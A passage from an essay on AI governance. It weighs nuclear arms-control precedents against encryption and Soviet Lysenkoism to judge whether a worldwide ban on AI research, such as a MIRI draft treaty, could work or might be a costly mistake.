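Optimists can point to decades of nuclear restraint. Only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons. Herzog and Parson noted in 2016 that every nuclear power except North Korea was observing a halt to testing, even though the treaty banning all tests was not in force. Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that very few factories can make them. Governments that can count warheads and seal containers of uranium could probably learn to count chips. On this reading, the main obstacle is political will, which has changed quickly before.

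Pessimists reply that these successes limited weapons and tests but left scientists free to study the subject. Direct bans on research were brief, applied to countries under foreign pressure, or covered work that few people were able or eager to do. The closest precedent for controlling AI methods is encryption, where the American government failed to contain the ideas even though only a few dozen people worked on them. Some apparent successes, such as the absence of cloned children, may owe little to law.

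The optimists have the better case on large training runs, and the pessimists on research into methods. But if better methods undermine the limit on training, governments will have to choose between abandoning the limit and trying to control research into methods, the kind of control with the worst record.

### Genetics in the Soviet Union

A ban can also be a mistake even if it succeeds. In the 1920s the Soviet Union was a world leader in genetics. When the British geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, the plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov was running about 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*.

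Vavilov's rival, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, believed that plants could inherit changes caused by their surroundings, and his school denied that genes existed. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to breed new crop varieties, but Lysenko promised them in two or three. After the war he told Stalin that a special wheat would yield 15,000 kilograms a hectare, about 20 times the usual harvest. Politicians found such promises hard to resist because the country had repeated famines. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

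Genetics research continued until August 1948, when Lysenko held a week-long meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy in Moscow. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) recounts that Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's speech beforehand. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In closing, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which made further criticism dangerous. Three of the eight recanted immediately, and four more did later.

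The minister for higher education then ordered universities to dismiss those who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine. That autumn, 127 teachers, including 66 professors, lost their posts. In all, several thousand people lost their jobs or rank. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. Bulgaria and China persecuted geneticists too, though East Germany largely ignored the doctrine. A few Soviet laboratories resumed genetics in 1956 and 1957, but the field recovered its place in teaching and research only after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also protected Lysenko, fell from power in 1964.

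Stalin suppressed genetics because he thought it false and politically hostile, whereas people who want to ban AI research fear it because it works. Terror and useless farming methods also did much of the harm, so the ban did not cause all of it. The episode is still relevant to AI in two ways.

Soviet ideologists planned a similar meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity. Borinskaya and colleagues write that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. A government that had agreed to an AI ban would be similarly tempted to exempt its military laboratories, even if they were doing the most dangerous work.

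The Soviet ban also applied only within the Eastern Bloc, so geneticists elsewhere kept working. The discovery of DNA's double helix in 1953 made Lysenko's ideas look absurd even to non-biologists. In 1955 more than 300 Soviet scientists, including physicists from the nuclear programme, signed a letter demanding an end to his dominance. An effective worldwide ban on AI research would leave no foreign laboratories to expose a mistake. The evidence would have to come from research the ban still allowed, and the MIRI draft would not require the two governments in charge to act on it.
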